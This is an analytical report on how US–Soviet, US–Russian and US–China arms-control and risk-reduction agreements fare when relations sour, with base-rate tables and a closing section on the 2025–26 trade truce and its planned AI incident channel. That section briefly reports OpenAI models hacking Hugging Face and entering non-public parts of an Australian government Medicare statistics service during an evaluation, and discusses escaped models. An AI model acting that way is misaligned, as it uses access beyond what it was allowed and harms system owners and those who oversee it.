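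Violations are harder to interpret. Nelson found them in 12 of the 34 agreements with data. Three of the seven transparency agreements had been violated, compared with three of the 11 that covered only nuclear weapons. Under one of the three transparency agreements, Austria and Yugoslavia had sent late notices of military movements. Under another, Russia had restricted observation flights. The third was the 1975 Helsinki accord, which Nelson counts as violated by the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Counting a late notice the same as an invasion makes notification rules look worse than they are. Breaches of these rules are also more visible because someone is expecting each message.

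Nelson's main claim about durability is that broad agreements last longer. In the dissertation, Nelson scores each agreement from 0 to 7 for breadth and for features such as data exchange, review conferences and warnings, and finds fewer withdrawals among those scoring above 3. Only three agreements scored 6 or 7. The main example is the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), whose success Nelson credits to its intrusive confidence-building measures. Since Nelson wrote, NATO has suspended that treaty after Russia's withdrawal, and the INF Treaty and New START, both with detailed inspections, have ended. Several agreements counted as surviving in 2013 had not yet been through their worst downturn in relations.

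Budlong found nearly the opposite about inspections, with agreements that lacked verification lasting longer. Agreements with a standing body for settling disputes also tended to last longer, which fits the usefulness of the annual naval reviews between Washington and Moscow. But Budlong measures longevity, not compliance. An agreement that nobody checks can stay on the books for decades because nobody catches a breach, so the finding may largely show that dormant agreements are rarely terminated. The case histories support a narrower claim than either thesis, that an agreement can last without inspectors if it is easy to check from a distance, as the launch notices are.

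### Comparing combinations of conditions

Two of the doctoral theses use qualitative comparative analysis, a method for samples too small for ordinary regression. The researcher marks each condition as present or absent in each case, groups the cases with the same conditions, and drops any condition that makes no difference to the outcome. The ten pairs of rivals below are invented.

| Similar arsenals? | Recent clashes? | Pairs of rivals | Pairs that signed |
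|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 3 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| No | No | 2 | 0 |

If the researcher accepts any row in which at least 75 per cent of pairs signed, the first two rows pass. Rivals with similar arsenals then pass with or without recent clashes, so the researcher concludes that similar arsenals are enough. Five of the six pairs with similar arsenals signed, a "consistency" of 0.83. They also make up five of the six pairs that signed, a "coverage" of 0.83. If the researcher required 80 per cent instead, one pair's decision would make the second row fail, and the conclusion would be that rivals sign when they have both similar arsenals and recent clashes.

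The theses also allow partial scores between 0 and 1. Consistency is then the sum of each case's smaller score (condition or outcome), divided by the sum of the condition scores. Nixon and Brezhnev score 1.0 for nuclear balance (the condition) and 0.8 for arms control (the outcome), and Reagan and Gorbachev score 0.8 and 1.0. The smaller scores add up to 1.6 and the nuclear balance scores to 1.8, so consistency for these two cases is 0.89.

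#### Nuclear-armed rivals

Bonin's 2016 University of New Mexico dissertation, *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, applied the method to 37 pairings of leaders between 1949 and 2010. The pairings are of the United States with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, of China with Russia and India, and of India with Pakistan. The five conditions are the nuclear balance, the conventional balance, hostility, whether the rivals have similar views on when to use nuclear weapons first, and whether they have similar views on how flexibly to use them. The outcome is the most ambitious arms control commitment the pair reached, with partial credit for keeping to earlier ones.

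Nuclear balance came closest to being a necessary condition for arms control, but its consistency was 0.83, below the usual threshold of 0.9. Breakthroughs such as SALT I, the INF Treaty and START I occurred when forces were balanced and the rivals' doctrines agreed at least in part. Bonin argues that shared ideas help rivals move from modest measures to real limits. This is plausible, but Bonin scored the doctrines knowing which pairs had signed agreements, which could have biased the scores.

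The sample also cannot separate the effect of nuclear balance from factors specific to China. All 18 pairings that include China fall below Bonin's line for arms control, and in all 18 one arsenal was far smaller than the other. A small arsenal may make a government unwilling to accept limits, or Chinese leaders may have been unwilling for other reasons. Bonin's data fit both explanations, but only the first predicts that China will become readier to negotiate as its arsenal grows.

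#### Conventional forces in Europe

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025), a Leiden doctoral thesis, compares agreements since the First World War that limited conventional forces between rivals. It defines an agreement as successful if the parties do not fight over the issue it was meant to settle, and as partly successful if they fight over it only after about 15 years or if a party withdraws in a dispute without war. Across 19 cases, giving tasks such as monitoring to an outside body was enough for an agreement to succeed, and not doing so was enough for it not to succeed. Great-power rivalry did not reliably lead to failure.

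A version of the same comparison with 22 agreements gave a different answer. It counted 13 successes, five partial successes and four failures. National caps agreed between great powers, with no outside body or demilitarised zone, were associated with failure. The examples were two interwar naval deals, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty, although the INF Treaty scored slightly above the midpoint between failure and success. Great-power agreements to keep forces out of particular places, such as Spitsbergen, the Åland Islands and the Turkish Straits, succeeded without much outside help. In one group of agreements with identical conditions, the Kosovo and Georgia ceasefires held while the Minsk agreements on Ukraine collapsed.

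The answer thus changed with a few cases, and elsewhere in the thesis Lippert finds only a weak correlation between outside bodies and success. The comparison also leaves out confidence-building measures, so the European results do not cover hotlines or notification rules. The failure of great-power caps matches the American and Russian experience since 2002. But the definition of success is based on war, so an agreement that everyone ignores can count as a success as long as nobody fights.

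### Relations at the time of signing

The clearest evidence on the state of relations comes from an appendix in which Lippert divides the period since 1919 into optimistic and negative phases and counts the conventional arms agreements European rivals signed in each. Of the 37 agreements, 29 were signed in optimistic phases, which total about 33 years, and 8 in negative phases, which total about 70. That is nearly nine agreements a decade in optimistic phases and about one in negative phases.

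Victors imposed some of the good-times agreements on defeated countries after the world wars, so these are weak evidence about bargains between equals. Leaving out everything before 1948 barely changes the ratio, with eight agreements in the roughly 14 years from 1987 to 2001 and five in the other 62 or so. The labels are a bigger problem, because Lippert codes 1948–86 as negative, yet a second table marks two agreements from those years, on Western Europe in 1954 and on Cyprus, as products of an optimistic setting. The negative phase also includes détente. Détente's main attempt to limit conventional forces, the talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact on reducing forces in central Europe, ran for 16 years and failed, according to Nelson.

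Bonin found no straight-line relationship between hostility and arms control. Calm was common among pairs of states that reached agreements, but even more common among pairs that did not. Sorting Bonin's scores by hostility and by whether China was involved makes the pattern clearer.

| Leader pairings | Number | Reached at least modest arms control | Reached limits or cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without China, more hostile | 8 | 6 | 1 |
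| Without China, less hostile | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| With China, more hostile | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With China, less hostile | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Outside the Chinese cases, hostile pairs reached modest agreements almost as often as calmer ones, but they seldom reached limits or cuts. The one exception is India and Pakistan in 1998–99, when they signed the Lahore memorandum and fought the Kargil war. These results are evidence against Gray's view that arms control is out of reach when rivals need it most, a point Bonin argues directly. They also fit the flight-safety rules that American and Russian officers agreed on for Syria in 2015. The cases are not independent, though, because a pair can count as a success for keeping its predecessors' agreements. Reagan and Brezhnev, for example, count as a success only because both still observed the SALT limits.

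Bonin's hostility scores conflict with the case histories in two places. They are ten-year weighted averages of military disputes, so they smooth over short lulls. They also count Kennedy and Khrushchev as one hostile pairing from 1961 to 1963, which makes the 1963 test ban look like an agreement made during a period of hostility, although it came in the calm after the Cuban crisis.

The second conflict is over which agreements count as arms control. Bonin's scale gives hotlines and similar crisis measures 0.4, below the threshold for arms control, so a pair that signed nothing else counts as a failure. Some Chinese agreements get no credit at all. Bush and Hu score zero although their governments signed an agreement on a defence telephone link in 2008, and Putin and Hu score zero although Russia and China agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices. Bonin concludes that rivals on consistently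 peaceful terms, such as Russia and China, never pursue arms control. If the launch notices counted, Russia and China would be an example of calm rivals signing the kind of measure that has lasted best elsewhere.

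## Base rates from the cases

No published dataset records whether agreements kept working after relations soured, so this section counts them from the case histories of American agreements with Moscow and Beijing. The entries in the two coding tables below are judgements based on those histories, and a question mark shows where a reasonable person could choose differently. The count excludes India, Pakistan and the Koreas because outside pressure and unequal strength shaped their agreements.

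### What each lull produced

| Lull | Signed a risk-reduction measure? | Did one start operating? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1959–60 | No | No | Only an arms limit, on Antarctica |
| US–Soviet, 1963–64 | Yes | Yes | Hotline |
| US–Soviet, 1969–79 | Yes | Yes | Incidents at Sea |
| US–Soviet, 1985–91 | Yes | Yes | Risk reduction centres, launch notices |
| US–Russian, 1992–2002 | Yes? | No? | Launch memorandum of December 2000 |
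| US–Russian, 2009–11 | No? | No? | A working group only |
| US–China, 1997–98 | Yes | Yes | Maritime agreement, leaders' hotline |
| US–China, 2013–15 | Yes | Yes | Encounter rules |
| US–China, early 2020 | No | No | Trade deal only |
| US–China, 2023–24 | Yes? | No? | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons |

Seven of the ten lulls yielded a signed measure, and five yielded one that started operating.

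Three lulls are hard to score. In the 1990s, besides the launch memorandum that neither side carried out, Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in 1994 that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists that pledge's status as unclear, and neither side can check where the other's missiles point. The reset of 2009–11 produced a working group on arms control and security, which stopped after Russia seized Crimea. The group set no rule on notice or conduct, so it counts as a no. The nuclear statement of 2024 counts as signed, but in November 2026 Opatowski found it unclear whether either government had followed it up. The AI talks agreed in 2023 met once, in Geneva, and counting them would turn that lull's second entry into a yes. Both counts stay at five if every doubt is resolved against the lulls and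 rise to eight if every doubt is resolved in their favour.

Seven out of ten does not mean that the next lull has a 70 per cent chance. A simple correction is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. If s of n past cases succeeded, the estimated chance for the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. It follows from assuming at the outset that every underlying rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. The estimated rate is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 67 per cent, for signed measures and (5 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 50 per cent, for measures that started operating.

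Under the same assumption, the underlying rate has a 95 per cent probability of lying between 39 and 89 per cent for signed measures and between 23 and 77 per cent for operating measures. The record therefore rules out the views that lulls almost never or almost always produce a working measure, but most rates in between remain plausible.

Changing how the lulls are divided makes less difference than the small sample does.

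| Treatment of the lulls | Lulls | Signed a measure | One started operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 10 | 7 (70%) | 5 (50%) |
| 1959–60 dropped, 1963–64 merged with détente, 1985–2002 as one lull | 7 | 5 (71%) | 4 (57%) |
| The same, with 2013–15 dropped too | 6 | 4 (67%) | 3 (50%) |
| 1990s split at Kosovo | 11 | 7 (64%) | 5 (45%) |

The shares barely move, but with only six lulls the 95 per cent range for operating measures widens to 18–82 per cent.

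### Which agreements outlasted a downturn

The next table covers only bilateral agreements. Hotline upgrades count as part of the hotline, and a package of similar agreements counts once. The "next downturn" is the first one after signing. For agreements with Moscow, the downturns are 1979–84, 2003–08 and the years from 2014. For agreements with Beijing, they are 1999–2001, 2018–23 and the tariff war of 2025. The Syrian memorandum was signed when relations with Moscow were already bad, so its next downturn is 2022.

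"Held" means both sides kept carrying out the agreement, even if its legal force had ended. "Interrupted" means one side stopped and later resumed. "Failed" includes agreements that never started, except those that stayed in force on paper, which count as "dormant".

| Agreement | Signed | Started operating | Next downturn | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk-reduction measures** | | | | |
| US–Soviet hotline | 1963, lull | Yes | Held | Apparently working |
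| Accidents Measures | 1971, lull | Unclear | Dormant | Dormant |
| Incidents at Sea | 1972, lull | Yes | Held | In force; no review announced since 2022 |
| Prevention of Nuclear War | 1973, lull | No? | Dormant | Dormant |
| Risk reduction centres | 1987, lull | Yes | Held | Apparently working |
| Launch notices | 1988, lull | Yes | Held | Working |
| Dangerous Military Activities | 1989, lull | Unclear | Dormant? | Dormant? |
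| Notice of bomber exercises | 1989, lull | Yes | Held | In force, little evidence |
| Launch memorandum | 2000, lull | No | Failed | Never started |
| Cyber notices | 2013, no lull | Yes | Dormant? | Unclear |
| Syria flight safety | 2015, no lull | Yes | Held? | Unclear |
| Ukraine deconfliction line | 2022, no lull | Yes | Untested | Unclear |
| US–China leaders' hotline | 1998, lull | Yes | Interrupted | Apparently working |
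| US–China maritime agreement | 1998, lull | Yes | Interrupted | Working |
| US–China defence telephone link | 2008, no lull | Yes | Interrupted | Unclear |
| US–China notification memorandum | 2014, lull | Unclear | Dormant | Dormant |
| US–China encounter rules | 2014, lull | Yes | Interrupted? | Working? |
| US–China cybercrime talks | 2015, lull | Yes | Failed | Stopped |
| US–China nuclear statement | 2024, lull | No? | Dormant | Dormant |
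| **Arms limits** | | | | |
| SALT I | 1972, lull | Yes | Held | Ended |
| ABM Treaty | 1972, lull | Yes | Held | Ended 2002 |
| Underground test limits | 1974–76, lull | Yes | Held | In force |
| SALT II | 1979, lull | Yes | Held | Ended 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1987, lull | Yes | Held? | Ended 2019 |
| START I | 1991, lull | Yes | Held | Expired 2009 |
| START II | 1993, lull | No | Failed | Never in force |
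| Moscow Treaty on warheads | 2002, lull | Yes | Held | Replaced 2011 |
| New START | 2010, lull | Yes | Held | Expired |
| US–China hacking promise | 2015, lull | Yes | Failed | Broken |
| **Joint technical programmes** | | | | |
| Science, space and health | 1972–74, lull | Yes | Failed? | Mostly ended |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction | 1992, lull | Yes | Held | Ended |
| Uranium purchase | 1993, lull | Yes | Held | Completed 2013 |
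| Plutonium disposition | 2000, lull | No | Failed | Renounced 2025 |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | 2000, lull | No | Failed | Never opened |

Some of the entries for 2026 rest on thin evidence. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi spoke by telephone in February. The call suggests that the leaders' line is in use but does not prove which line they used. Moscow's latest direct statement on bomber exercises predates New START's expiry. In Interfax's *Vacuum in arms control will appear from Feb 2026*, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed Russia's commitment to both the launch and the exercise notices.

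Eighteen of the 19 measures have been through a downturn. Of those, six held, four were interrupted, six were dormant and two failed. The share that lasted depends on whether interrupted and dormant measures count as lasting.

| Class and rule | Lasted / tested | Share | Rule of succession | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, dormant ones counted as lasting | 16/18 | 89% | 85% | 67–97% |
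| Measures, dormant ones counted as failures | 10/18 | 56% | 55% | 34–76% |
| Measures, interrupted ones counted as failures too | 6/18 | 33% | 35% | 16–57% |
| Arms limits | 8/10 | 80% | 75% | 48–94% |
| Joint technical programmes | 2/5 | 40% | 43% | 12–78% |

In the second row, which is closest to the definition of "lasting" used for the cases, measures did worse than arms limits in the next downturn, though the ranges overlap. One reason is that governments are more careful about signing caps. They give up nothing by pledging to consult, so the measures include weak pledges as well as the hotline, whereas governments seldom sign weak caps. The caps they did sign were also fairly easy to keep. Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that Cold War agreements rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear forces much.

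Arms limits also benefit from a mild test, since relations with Moscow were poor in 2003–08 but much worse after 2014. If 2014 is the test for everything signed with Moscow between 1985 and 2002, the INF Treaty fails, and START I and the Moscow Treaty drop out because they had already ended. Five of eight arms limits then survive. Cooperative Threat Reduction also fails and the uranium purchase drops out, so none of four joint programmes survives. The figures for measures do not change.

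As of 2026, one of the ten arms limits is still in force, the cap on underground explosions. By comparison, six of the 19 measures are working or apparently working, and another seven are in force with little or no sign of use.

Treaties with many members have lasted better. When the seven multilateral limits from the case histories are included (Antarctica, the partial test ban, outer space, the seabed, non-proliferation, biological weapons and conventional forces in Europe), 13 of 17 limits lasted through the next downturn. Six of those seven treaties are still in force, although Moscow broke the biological weapons ban on a large scale. Part of the reason may be that leaving such a treaty offends more than one government.

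### Which lulls left something that lasted

Counting by lull answers the question most directly. Three of the ten lulls (1963–64, 1969–79 and 1985–91) produced a measure that worked without interruption through the next downturn. The rule of succession gives an estimate of 4/12, or 33 per cent, with a range of 11 to 61 per cent. Including interrupted measures adds 1997–98 and 2013–15, which brings the count to five of ten.

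All three cases of an unbroken measure are US–Soviet, and none of the four closed US–China lulls has produced one. For the US–China lulls alone, the rule gives (0 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 17 per cent, but the range runs from about 1 to 52 per cent, so four failures are too few to show that an unbroken measure with Beijing is very unlikely.

### Signings per year inside and outside lulls

The comparison covers Washington and Moscow from the thaw of September 1959, and Washington and Beijing from Jiang Zemin's state visit in October 1997. Both periods end in October 2025, when the present truce began. Together they total 94 years, and the ten lulls account for about 38 of them.

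| Rivals | Lull years | Measures signed | Per year | Other years | Measures signed | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian | 32.8 | 9 | 0.27 | 33.3 | 3 | 0.09 |
| US–China | 5.5 | 6 | 1.09 | 22.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Both | 38.3 | 15 | 0.39 | 55.8 | 4 | 0.07 |

Rivals signed measures about five and a half times as often in lulls as outside them. The ratio for China looks far larger, but it depends on a few months of summit diplomacy, which produced two agreements in 1998 and three in 2014–15. Rivals signed all ten arms limits and all five joint programmes during lulls, and signed only measures at other times.

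All four of the measures signed outside lulls started operating, compared with nine of the 15 signed inside them. Counting only measures that clearly operated lowers the ratio to about 3.3. Four cases are few, but governments that sign an agreement without needing something to announce at a summit probably have a use for it.

### Failure rates and ten-year survival

Downturns differ in length, so another approach is to ask how often agreements end per year of operation. One agreement operating for one year is an agreement-year. The failure rate, λ, is

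λ = endings / agreement-years

If an agreement's risk of ending is constant, its chance of lasting ten years is e^(−10λ), where λ is the yearly rate at which such agreements end. This is the continuous version of multiplying together ten yearly chances of survival.

Only agreements that started operating enter the calculation. An agreement that is still running adds its years but no ending. So does one that the parties completed or replaced, which is why START I, SALT I and the uranium purchase add no endings. For arms limits the years are 7 for SALT I, 30 for the ABM Treaty, 52 for the underground test limits, 7 for SALT II, 32 for the INF Treaty, 18 for START I, 9 for the Moscow Treaty, 16 for New START and 3 for the hacking promise. They add up to 174. Five of these agreements ended without a successor, so

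λ = 5 / 174 = 0.029

and ten-year survival is e^(−0.29), or 75 per cent. Multiplying ten yearly chances of 97.1 per cent gives almost the same answer.

| Class and rule | Agreements | Agreement-years | Endings | λ | Ten-year survival | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures, anything in force counted as alive | 18 | 506 | 1 | 0.002 | 98% | 90–100% |
| Measures that clearly operated, dormancy counted as an ending | 13 | 320 | 3 | 0.009 | 91% | 76–98% |
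| Arms limits | 9 | 174 | 5 | 0.029 | 75% | 51–91% |
| Joint technical programmes | 3 | 52 | 2 | 0.038 | 68% | 25–95% |

Where there is no recent public evidence that an agreement is in use, the second row counts only the years up to the last such evidence. That is 2022 for the two military lines with Russia, and 2024 for the defence link with China and the bomber notices. The three endings are the US–China cybercrime talks, the 2013 cyber arrangement with Russia and the Incidents at Sea reviews. The reviews may resume, as they have after a previous gap. Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016) reports that the annual meeting still took place in 2016, although the US Navy had no other regular communication with Russia's. Counting the Incidents at Sea agreement as surviving raises ten-year survival to 94 per cent.

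Measures last longer than arms limits once they start, but they are less likely to start. Thirteen of the 19 signed measures (68 per cent) clearly started, compared with nine of ten arms limits. Multiplying the share that started by the ten-year survival rate gives a newly signed measure an estimated 62 per cent chance of lasting ten years (0.68 × 0.91), compared with 68 per cent for an arms limit (0.9 × 0.75) and 41 per cent for a joint programme. Over thirty years, the estimates are 52 per cent for measures and 38 per cent for arms limits.

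Assuming a constant λ is a simplification. Three of the five arms-limit endings came in the 17 agreement-years since the start of 2018, a rate of 18 per cent a year, compared with 1.3 per cent a year before that. An agreement would have a 17 per cent chance of lasting ten years at the recent rate and an 88 per cent chance at the older one. Choosing 2018 as the dividing line after seeing the endings exaggerates the contrast, but the change may be real. For decades Washington and Moscow negotiated on arms separately from their other disputes, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that this is probably no longer possible. If so, the older record overstates how long new caps are likely to last.

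### Why the rates are less solid than they look

#### Agreements that have not ended

Some of the agreements are still in force, so their final lifespans are unknown. Counting agreement-years corrects for this only if future years resemble past ones. The US–China nuclear statement has existed for two years and the Ukraine line for four, so neither is much evidence of how long such agreements typically last. Even the older agreements still in force could fail, because the downturn with Russia has not ended. A launch notice sent in 2026 shows that the 1988 agreement has lasted so far.

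#### Agreements that share a cause

The intervals assume that the cases are independent, and many are not. The risk reduction centres, the launch notices and the bomber notices all depend on the same two offices, so one order in Moscow could stop all three. Counting them as one measure changes the lasting share from ten of 18 to eight of 16. The Chinese agreements are also linked, because Beijing has often suspended its military contacts together. The true ranges are therefore wider than the tables show, but there are too few cases for a standard correction to give a precise figure.

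#### Failures that drop out of the record

Lists of agreements tend to omit those that came to nothing. The Russia Matters list, as of January 2020, covers 13 bilateral arrangements but leaves out the launch memorandum and the Joint Data Exchange Center, neither of which ever operated. It also describes the 1973 pledge on preventing nuclear war as in force, which is formally true.

The coding here has similar gaps, mostly official forums that met for a while and stopped:

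- the US–Russian working group of 2009
- a US–China diplomatic and security dialogue that held its second and last meeting in 2018, according to Alberque and colleagues
- the US–Russian strategic dialogue that began in 2021 and ended after the invasion of Ukraine, as Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) recounts
- the US–China nuclear talks of November 2023, which Liang reports were not sustained

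Adding all four as failures lowers the share of lasting measures from 56 to 45 per cent. But some lasting measures are missing too, such as the 1979 US–China science agreement, which the two governments renewed in narrower form in December 2024.

The largest gap in the cases is proposals that nobody signed. In 2008 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that missile tests could cause a misunderstanding and lead to nuclear war. Both were optimistic about finding an arrangement, but Alberque and colleagues found no evidence that they did. In May 2026 the State Department said that its proposals for launch notices and crisis communication among the five recognised nuclear powers had not won consensus.

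The 70 per cent figure counts a lull as a success if it yields any measure, but a forecaster usually wants to know about one particular proposal. The US–China annex on missile launches, for example, was under discussion in the lulls of 2013–15, early 2020 and 2023–24, but the two governments did not sign it in any of them. The rule of succession puts the chance that they will sign it in the next lull at (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 20 per cent. The Chinese submarine missile test of July 2026, of which Beijing reportedly gave Washington little notice, is no reason to raise that estimate.

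#### Lulls dated with hindsight

In April 2017 Trump and Xi held a friendly summit, and their governments opened new dialogues. That August their militaries agreed on direct communication between senior generals. These steps looked at the time like the start of better relations, but they are easy to overlook because of the 2018 trade war. A looser reading of the signs would make 2017 an eleventh lull, and eight of the 11 would then have produced a signed measure.

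Counting it outside the lulls adds the generals' agreement to the signings made in bad times. A working group on crisis communication, which first met in October 2020, also belongs with those signings. Alberque and colleagues mention a space hotline that the two countries set up in 2015, during a lull. Including all three makes signings about four times as frequent in lulls, rather than five and a half times.

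#### Crises that cause both the calm and the agreement

A scare such as the Cuban missile crisis can produce both a lull and an agreement, so the higher rate of signing in lulls does not show that calm produces agreements. The 1963 hotline counts as a signing in a lull, but the calm may have contributed only a convenient time to sign.

There are too few lulls to compare reliably those that followed a military scare with those that did not. The reset of 2009 and the trade deal of 2020 followed no recent confrontation between the two rivals' own forces, and neither led to a risk-reduction measure. Détente began seven years after the Cuban missile crisis and led to several. The forecast for a signed agreement during a lull without a recent scare should therefore probably be somewhat below 70 per cent, but these cases don't show how far below.

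## The US–China trade truce of 2025–26 and its AI understandings

The truce that began at Busan in October 2025 arose from a dispute over tariffs and rare earths rather than a military scare, much like the reset of 2009 and the trade deal of 2020. It clearly meets the criteria used to date the earlier lulls, since leaders have visited each other's capitals, officials have resumed talks and both governments have paused tariffs. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met four times since the truce began. Their governments have agreed on an AI dialogue, a channel for AI incidents and a memorandum on military crises, but most of this exists only in official statements, and the American and Chinese versions do not always match.

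### A truce renewed in short steps

In the spring of 2025, US and Chinese tariffs on each other's goods briefly passed 100 per cent. The two governments then suspended most of the increases for a few months at a time. In August, Washington extended its suspension until 10 November 2025 and left a 10 per cent tariff in place, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Continues the Suspension of the Heightened Tariffs* (2025).

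At Busan the two leaders agreed to a one-year truce. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, "effectively eliminate" its export controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chip makers. Commersant.ge, a Georgian news site, describes the rare-earth promise as only a delay in new controls, and adds that China agreed to buy at least 25 million tons of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028. Its description of the rare-earth promise seems closer to what happened, since eleven months later the White House was still trying to restore rare-earth shipments to levels it considered appropriate.

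None of those commitments concerned AI. AI came up at the Beijing summit of May 2026, and at first only Chinese accounts mentioned it. The leaders agreed there to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the planned dialogue with the Geneva talks of 2024, which ended without a joint statement, a project or any rules. The American fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers two new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and the return of American beef and poultry to Chinese shops.

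By July, officials in both capitals were planning a September session on AI, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. Bessent was a convenient choice because he already ran the trade talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but the Treasury does not test AI models or defend networks.

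Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argued before the talks that neither government had an institution with the capacity to test models, authority over national security, and the ability to coordinate diplomacy. Even if both governments wanted an agreement, they could therefore send delegations that were unable to settle anything, much as the technical experts and diplomats had talked past each other in Geneva.

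### The September texts

The AI session took place in New York just before Xi's visit to Washington, during the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry disclosed it at a regular press conference on 24 September and called it the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent said the Americans had proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

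That same morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. Roytburg sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy. The gap is narrower than it looks, because Trump was rejecting something closer to an arms limit, and a duty to warn one rival about accidents does not limit what American companies may build.

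Xi's visit from 23 to 25 September ended with eight agreed results, listed in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The seventh, on AI, has three parts: a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, a further session of that dialogue in November 2026, and a promise to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

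The White House published its own list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both governments, which are nearly the same sentence by sentence, so officials almost certainly negotiated the wording. The differences are small. The Americans wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese wrote that they had agreed to establish it. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

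The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This is harmless as long as both terms mean the same thing, but it would matter if the governments ever had to define which systems the channel covers, since an official could read "super intelligence" as excluding ordinary models.

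Foreign Minister Wang Yi went a little further than either list. According to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang said the leaders had agreed to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Neither government has explained this commitment, which could mean anything from sharing intelligence on criminals to restraining each other's spies.

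Analysts disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The older cases support Wang's reasoning, since agreements that gave particular officers regular duties lasted best, but in September no official had such duties on the AI channel.

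### Who would answer, and about what

Berkowitz wrote the day after the summit that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later neither point was any clearer, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent had said that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models, but neither government had said who would staff the channel or what the recipient should do next.

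Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why a threshold is hard to write. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Neither victim was Chinese. Washington might have to tell Beijing about both incidents if the test is a serious incident involving a country's own models, as Bessent put it in November, but about neither if the test is national security, the wording he used in September.

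Beijing would have good reason to want the broader test, because a model that can get into an Australian government system might also get into a Chinese one. American officials would have reason to resist it because, unlike a missile launch notice, a notice about an escaped model could reveal what the newest American systems can do and how a laboratory lost control of one. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in arms inspections, and it is more severe for AI incidents than for anything the risk reduction centres handle.

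The US Air Force drafts its own launch notices because it fires the missile, but private companies run most advanced AI models. A duty officer can therefore pass on only what a company has noticed and told its government.

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria for giving notice and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with small exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he thought distrust could hinder even those. EconoTimes reports both views. They are compatible, because agreed criteria would be of little use to officials who had never exchanged a message.

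The channel has so far grown out of talks between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier for trade. In 1995, Norway warned Russia's foreign ministry about a research rocket, but the warning went no further. A warning that an AI agent is loose on Chinese networks would have to reach the people defending those networks within hours, and trade delegations are poorly placed to deliver it.

#### Did the November session happen?

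Bessent said in the second week of November that the two countries had launched a new AI dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected it to cover safeguards for advanced models, including checks before release, and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, and by early December neither appears to have announced that a session had taken place.

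The November session more likely than not did not take place on schedule. Its date was one of the few commitments in the September text that outsiders could check, and a completed session would have been easy to advertise when the presidents met in Shenzhen. The two sides may still have met quietly, since the September session became public only because a Chinese spokesman mentioned it some days afterwards.

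The dialogue's place inside the trade talks could help or hurt it. Trade negotiators met five times between May and October 2025 because tariffs were so high, so a new tariff fight would not necessarily stop them talking. But the same officials also bargain over chips, so either side could agree to meet on AI accidents only in exchange for a concession on another issue. The American and Soviet naval officers could not easily do this because they dealt only with incidents at sea.

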